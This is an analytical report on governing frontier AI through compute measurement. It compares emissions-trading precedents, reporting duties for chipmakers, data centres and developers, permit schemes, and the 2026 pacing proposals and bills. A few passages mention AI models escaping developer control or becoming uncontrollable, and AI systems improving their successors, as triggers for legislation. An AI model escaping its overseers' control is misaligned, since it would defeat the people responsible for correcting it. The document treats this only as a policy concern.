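All five schemes started with large sources or their suppliers. Only some took other first steps, such as relying on existing meters or requiring reports alone. Good existing records helped the CFC controls start quickly, but shipping also had good fuel records and took more than a decade. The difference was partly political, since countries had agreed on binding limits for CFCs before the United States wrote its rules.

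In some schemes, data improved only after permits arrived. The EU's carbon market produced the verified figures that governments had lacked, and plants in Surat reported more consistently once missing data cost them money. In China, however, companies had a financial reason to cheat. Automatic readings and quick penalties may explain why Surat did better, but the Chinese market was far larger, so the comparison is only suggestive.

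Regulators can't learn from a reporting period how companies will behave when a false figure saves them money. They can prepare by auditing reports as strictly as they will when permits begin, and by making sure the measurements can be used as legal evidence. They would also need to decide how to treat old missing data before companies have to pay for it.

Reporting can make later permits less reliable. If companies expect free permits in proportion to their reported past use, they have a reason to overstate their use now and understate it later. A company that used 100 units but reported 110 could receive 10% more permits for years. Surat's regulator avoided this by allocating permits according to boiler capacity. Capacity was a poor measure of emissions, but it had been recorded before the regulator announced the market, so plants had no chance to inflate it.

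## Which firms and activities could be regulated first?

The developers of the largest AI models are the best candidates for the first safety requirements, because few companies train such models and only they can change how a model behaves. Chipmakers are the best candidates to be the first required to report chip counts. Nobody yet has good enough data to support tradable permits for computation.

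The table compares five places in the supply chain where a law could apply. "Everyday use" means running finished models for customers or staff.

| Link | Number of firms | Accuracy | Coverage | Who can verify | What the data would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | about ten, since few can design or make advanced chips | close to exact, because makers count finished packages | high outside China, where outsiders rely on analysts | auditors, who can compare chipmakers' records with memory makers' | quarterly reports now, and permits per chip if the producing countries agreed |
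| Chip holdings | unknown, since resellers serve many small buyers | good for owners with inventories, poor after resale | partial, because owners don't have to register | inspectors, who can test chips drawn at random | a register of large owners, but no national caps |
| Data-centre capacity | hundreds of large sites, run by fewer operators | good for metered power, rough for computing speed | good for the largest sites, which are hard to hide | electricity suppliers and inspectors, who don't depend on the operator | reports, and duties above a certain size |
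| Training runs | perhaps five to twenty developers, because large runs cost so much | within about 30% if the developer keeps good logs | good for released models, poor for secret ones | cloud companies in part, since they see chip-hours but not code | a threshold for further duties |
| Everyday use | a few large services and countless small ones, since anyone can run an open model | unknown, because nobody has to count the operations | low, since private use leaves no public trace | nobody fully, because a bill doesn't show what the chips did | a survey |

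Activities lower in the table are closer to any harm but less well documented, so people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about which to regulate first.

### The case for chipmakers

A requirement on chipmakers would cover every new chip while a company with good records still holds it. American officials had the same advantage when they limited ozone-destroying chemicals by regulating five producers.

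A production count would also soon cover most of the world's computing capacity, even if officials left most older chips out of the register. If capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made after the duty began would provide 60% of it after one year and 84% after two.

Control over new chips could also bring developers into a scheme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that only companies that accept oversight of their training runs should get the latest chips. State-of-the-art chips are scarce, so a developer would have a strong reason to join. That reason would be weaker for a company that could rent the same chips from someone else.

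The main weakness of regulating chipmakers is that they don't know whether a chip will be used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films. Most governments also have no major AI chip designer or factory within their borders, so they could regulate only imports.

The United States has most of the chip designers, and it already issues export licences for chips, which are a form of permit. But a licence shows only that a sale is permitted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, so a count based on licences would have overstated the buyers' holdings by nearly 880,000 chips.

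Politicians may not accept a seller's own count either. Nvidia's chief executive said earlier in 2026 that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged him on this at a hearing in December. A register with independent inspections could have settled the question.

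### The case for large data centres

Any government can regulate the buildings in its own territory. A large data centre can't move, and it needs land, power and usually several permits before it opens, so officials can ask for information at that stage.

American voters also want more control over data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A reporting duty for these sites might therefore pass sooner than one for chipmakers, even if it produced no better data.

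The bills so far mostly concern energy and its costs. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their use of energy and water. Like the European reports, these figures wouldn't show how many AI chips a site has. Legislators could fix this by also requiring a count of chips by model, which would cost little for operators that own their servers.

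Data centres are a good place to collect reports but a poor place to impose safety duties, because a data-centre rule couldn't distinguish between uses. An operator can use the same hall to answer customers' questions by day and train a model at night. A safety duty based on size would apply equally to a medical imaging service and a leading AI laboratory if they had the same number of chips. Companies can also build new sites in another country, although they can't move existing ones.

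### The case for developers

Developers decide what a model learns, how they test it and when they release it. Regulators can therefore require them to make specific changes, such as improving security or running another round of tests, whereas rules for chipmakers can only make computing scarcer or more expensive.

The burden would also fall on few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that only a few can do the largest training runs, which they do only once or twice a year. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that training compute indicates how much regulation a developer can afford. At the Joint Research Centre study's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, and a $1 million audit would add about 1.4% to that.

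American legislators have mostly chosen this order. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft released in June 2026, would cover companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. These would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even those that sell nothing, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Applying this threshold to a company such as Google would require a rule for separating its AI research from its other work.

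A company's market value would be a less reliable test. Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposal would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define "AI company". A private company's value also depends on what investors last paid, so a funding round could bring a company under the law even if its activities hadn't changed.

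The main objection to starting with developers is that they report their own compute. This matters less if the compute figure only decides who is covered. An auditor doesn't need to know training compute to within 30% to check whether a company far above the threshold has a safety plan and follows it. Illinois will require annual independent audits of this kind from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of the new state and federal rules.

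The three orders conflict less for reporting than for permits, because chipmakers, data centres and developers could all start reporting at once, and each set of figures would help check the others. Legislators have to choose where to start when a duty is expensive or could stop a company from acting. The evidence favours starting with developers for safety duties of that kind.

### Is compute the wrong thing to count?

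Sara Hooker's objection that training compute is a poor guide to risk applies to all three orders. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that compute imperfectly predicts what a model can do, which in turn imperfectly predicts how much harm it will cause.

Suppose that compute has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.7 with risk. If compute affects risk only through capability, its correlation with risk is:

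0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

The square of that figure is about 0.31, so compute would explain about 31% of the variation in risk. Even a perfect count of compute would leave the other 69% unexplained. These correlations are invented, and nobody has a good enough measure of risk to calculate the real ones.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports using compute thresholds to decide which models need closer examination, but opposes using them for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

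In 2026, American officials restricted AI models based on their capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of the models that had triggered the restrictions. Officials could have used training compute to choose which models to test, but not to identify the capabilities that worried them.

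However, measures that track harm more closely are harder to prove. As Baker Botts describes it, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The threat would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. This test addresses danger directly, but it depends on a forecast that a developer could dispute at length. Compute is a worse measure of danger, but officials can use it before a model exists.

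### Tradable permits for large training runs

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes tradable permits for large training runs. A regulator would define which runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used, and could trade those permits.

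The number of permits would also depend on safety. Independent evaluators would examine each developer's safeguards and the risk that people would misuse its models, and set a multiplier:

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no values. Suppose permits cost $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical price used earlier, and a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. It would pay $80 million with a multiplier of 0.8 and $150 million with a multiplier of 1.5. Better safeguards could save it up to $70 million, which is the main attraction of the scheme.

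Christoph argues that compute is suitable for permits because it is "metered, logged and billed", and compares it to carbon emissions measured at a smokestack. A smokestack monitor measures the gas that the permits cover, but cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Christoph's permits would cover computation. To calculate computation from chip-hours, the regulator would also need utilisation figures from the developer. A company that trains on its own chips has no outside bill.

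The scheme could charge for chip-hours instead, with a different rate for each model of chip. This would be much easier to verify but, like a permit for each chip, it wouldn't limit total FLOP.

The multiplier adds a second source of error. Christoph prefers compute to capability partly because judging a model's capabilities is subjective, but his evaluators would have to make a similar judgement to set the multiplier. If the compute measurement and the multiplier each had an independent 30% error, the number of permits needed would have an error of about 42%.

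He proposes random audits with rising penalties, so that evasion costs more than compliance. In the example, a developer with a multiplier of 1 would owe $100 million and could save $30 million by under-reporting its compute by 30%. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million to make under-reporting unprofitable. If auditors recognised consistent false records only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million. The EU can fine all but the smallest AI developers at most 3% of worldwide turnover, which reaches $300 million only if a company's turnover is at least $10 billion.

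Christoph acknowledges several of the difficulties, including over-allocation in early carbon markets and developers that split their work to stay below a threshold, but argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. That may be true of a small charge on large runs, but it is harder to defend for a strict cap, because the regulator would have to set the cap without verified figures for past compute, as the EU did with carbon.

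### An example with ten developers

Suppose that ten developers each report 10^27 FLOP, and each report has a standard error of 30%, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Their reported total is 10^28. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the total is:

√10 × 3 × 10^26 ≈ 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 9.5% of the total, because some developers report too much and others too little. A government that only wanted to know how much compute the industry used could accept that.

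If all ten developers use the same flawed formula, their errors don't cancel. A 30% bias makes the total wrong by 3 × 10^27 FLOP, as much as three of the developers reported combined.

| | Independent errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the total | about 9.5% | 30% |
| Error in each developer's bill | 30% | 30% |
| Error in a $100 million bill | $30 million | $30 million |
| Main consequence | money moves between competitors | the cap is too loose or too tight |

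Each developer's bill is equally uncertain whether the measurement errors are independent or come from a shared bias. With independent errors, about three of the ten bills would probably be wrong by more than 30%, and some developers would pay for compute they hadn't used while rivals got some for free. With a shared bias, all ten would pay too much or too little by the same proportion. Competition between them would be fairer, but the regulator wouldn't know how much compute it had allowed.

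Real errors would probably be partly shared and partly independent. If a shared bias contributed 20 percentage points and independent errors contributed 22, each developer's error would still be about 30%, the square root of the sum of their squares. The error in the total would be about 21%, and adding more developers could not reduce it below 20%.

A regulator could reduce a shared bias by testing the formula on a standard workload and correcting it for everyone, but reducing independent errors would require better logs at each company. Industry totals could therefore become reliable well before individual bills do.

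### Allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January 2026, revised May 2026) proposes permits for everyday use instead. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's energy use and help smaller companies compete. They leave training out because they think limiting it would harm research.

Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year according to this formula:

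A = O × B × C

A is the company's allowance. O is its output, which the paper measures as the FLOP it uses. B is a benchmark for how much power each FLOP should take, and C is an assistance factor that officials could raise for a company with clean energy or lower for one that had broken the rules. A company whose own power use per FLOP is E could then perform F = A ÷ E operations, or:

F = O × C × B ÷ E

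If C is 1 and the company exactly meets the benchmark, F equals O, so the company can use as much computation as before. If it instead needs 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark, it can use 25% more computation or sell the surplus. The formula rewards efficiency but sets no fixed cap on computation. Because O follows the company's own use, the total allowance can grow as AI services grow, as in China's output-based carbon market.

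Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that their system would reduce computation. They model a company that gains from using more FLOP but pays a cost a for each one. The letter k describes how quickly extra FLOP improve performance. The company's best choice is:

without allowances: x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

with allowances at price b: x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1 because it could have sold each unit it uses.

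The proof treats the allocation as fixed, though, while the formula makes it rise with the company's use. Let r be C × B ÷ E, the allowance a company receives for each unit it uses. If the allocation adjusted immediately, the company would need to buy only the remaining share, 1 − r, and its best choice would be:

x = (k ÷ (a + b(1 − r)))^(1/(k+1))

For a company at the benchmark, r is 1 and the price of allowances cancels out, so it goes back to using 10 units. An efficient company with an r of 1.5 would use 14.1 units. Bornstein and Bedi mention a two-year rolling average as one way to measure output, which would delay and weaken this effect. Officials would have to fix allocations in advance to be sure of the reduction.

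The paper also gives the benchmark in watts per FLOP, but watts measure how fast a company uses energy, and a yearly account needs energy per FLOP, in a unit such as joules. An H100 server that draws 1.275 kilowatts per chip and runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak uses about 3.2 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, or roughly 900 gigawatt-hours for 10^27 FLOP.

No public or official record measures the FLOP used in running models. Cloud companies record chip-hours, and AI services record requests or tokens. Bornstein and Bedi have to estimate OpenAI's total from its number of prompts:

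2.5 × 10^9 prompts a day × 8 × 10^14 FLOP × 365 days ≈ 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year

They round this up to 10^27. The figure of 8 × 10^14 assumes a model that uses all of its half a trillion parameters for each token, and an average of 750 tokens per prompt and response combined. Using only a tenth of the parameters for each token would cut the total by a factor of ten, while longer chains of reasoning would raise it.

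An estimate based on hardware is more than seven times as high as the one based on prompts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for inference. At 20% utilisation, half of those chips would perform about 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The comparison isn't exact, because the chip figure is for the end of a year of fast growth and the prompt figure may leave out some services. But an allowance system couldn't work with a gap that large.

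The formula gives a company more allowances if it reports more FLOP, so better meters alone wouldn't solve the problem. A company that overstated its use by 10% would get 10% more allowances and look more efficient. It could also describe some of its everyday use as research, which is outside the scheme. For example, generating synthetic training data uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer.

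A charge on electricity would avoid much of this. Bornstein and Bedi discuss an earlier proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. On the 900 gigawatt-hours in the example, the tax would be about $47 million, and officials could calculate it from a meter reading without a FLOP count. Bornstein and Bedi object that it would penalise sites with clean energy and encourage companies to move abroad. Both objections are fair, although a lower rate for clean power could answer the first.

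### What the calls to slow down would measure

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

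The letter doesn't specify a unit to measure, but the companies would need one because they compete with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a shared view among AI leaders that a slowdown may be needed but that no company can risk slowing down alone. Each would want proof that its rivals had slowed down too.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to get that proof by giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check safety practices and examine training as it happened. He called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Evaluators would get information that no power meter or cloud bill contains, but they would need safeguards against the conflicts of interest found among auditors elsewhere.

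In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Officials could extend the wait.

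The length of a wait is easy to measure if someone knows when it started and whether the company kept to it. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, during which it will still use the new model for security and safety research. An evaluator would therefore have to know the purpose of each research job, since chip use would be the same either way. If a company finished a leading model every 120 days, each model could help build its successor for 30 days after a 90-day wait, or for 106 days after a 14-day wait.

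Amodei's pacing principle would let authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed a certain level without matching safeguards. Authorities would need to measure both capability and safety, neither of which can be measured by compute.

Hardware records could help with some of Amodei's other plans. Anthropic says it has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, while smaller research continues. Cloud bills and power readings might show whether a very large run had started anyway. Amodei also wants to block shipments of AI chips to China and end remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Enforcing these restrictions would depend on tracking chips and identifying cloud customers.

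The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, set limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities or on the inputs it uses to develop them. Those inputs could presumably include training compute.

A limit on growth in training compute would need more accurate measurement than a threshold would. Suppose a developer doubles its training compute in a year, and each year's figure has an independent error of 30%. The ratio between the figures has an error of about 42%, so the doubling could easily look like growth of anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.8-fold. The same percentage bias in both years would cancel when officials divided one figure by the other. Companies would therefore have to use the same method every year, even if it was imperfect.

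### What governments had done by December 2026

Political leaders at first rejected the idea of slowing down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September commentary, Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook".

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports outside evaluation, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors will examine safety, and the published deadline does not require a count of compute.

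The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. This would be a start on the tools the employees requested, but no agreed verification method exists yet.

Congress has several bills to choose from, and none had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What officials would have to judge or measure | Power over developers |
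|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | safety standards, growth in capabilities, or development inputs | embedded government evaluators, and orders blocking release |
| MONITOR Act | whether each advanced model is safe enough | a licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act | whether a model is dangerous, based on outside reviews | power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Casar–Sanders bill | whether an AI system is too powerful for people to control | a permanent ban |

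Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three regulatory bills and the first to directly address pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes the proposed ban, whose supporters argue that slowing down isn't enough. The ban would also be the hardest to measure, because officials would have to decide that a system was uncontrollable, ideally before it was finished.

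The MONITOR Act comes closest to a permit scheme, but its permits would cover the release of each model and wouldn't be tradable. None of these bills, as described so far, would create a market in compute.

Legislation would also take time to work. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If sales of AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, they would quadruple by then.
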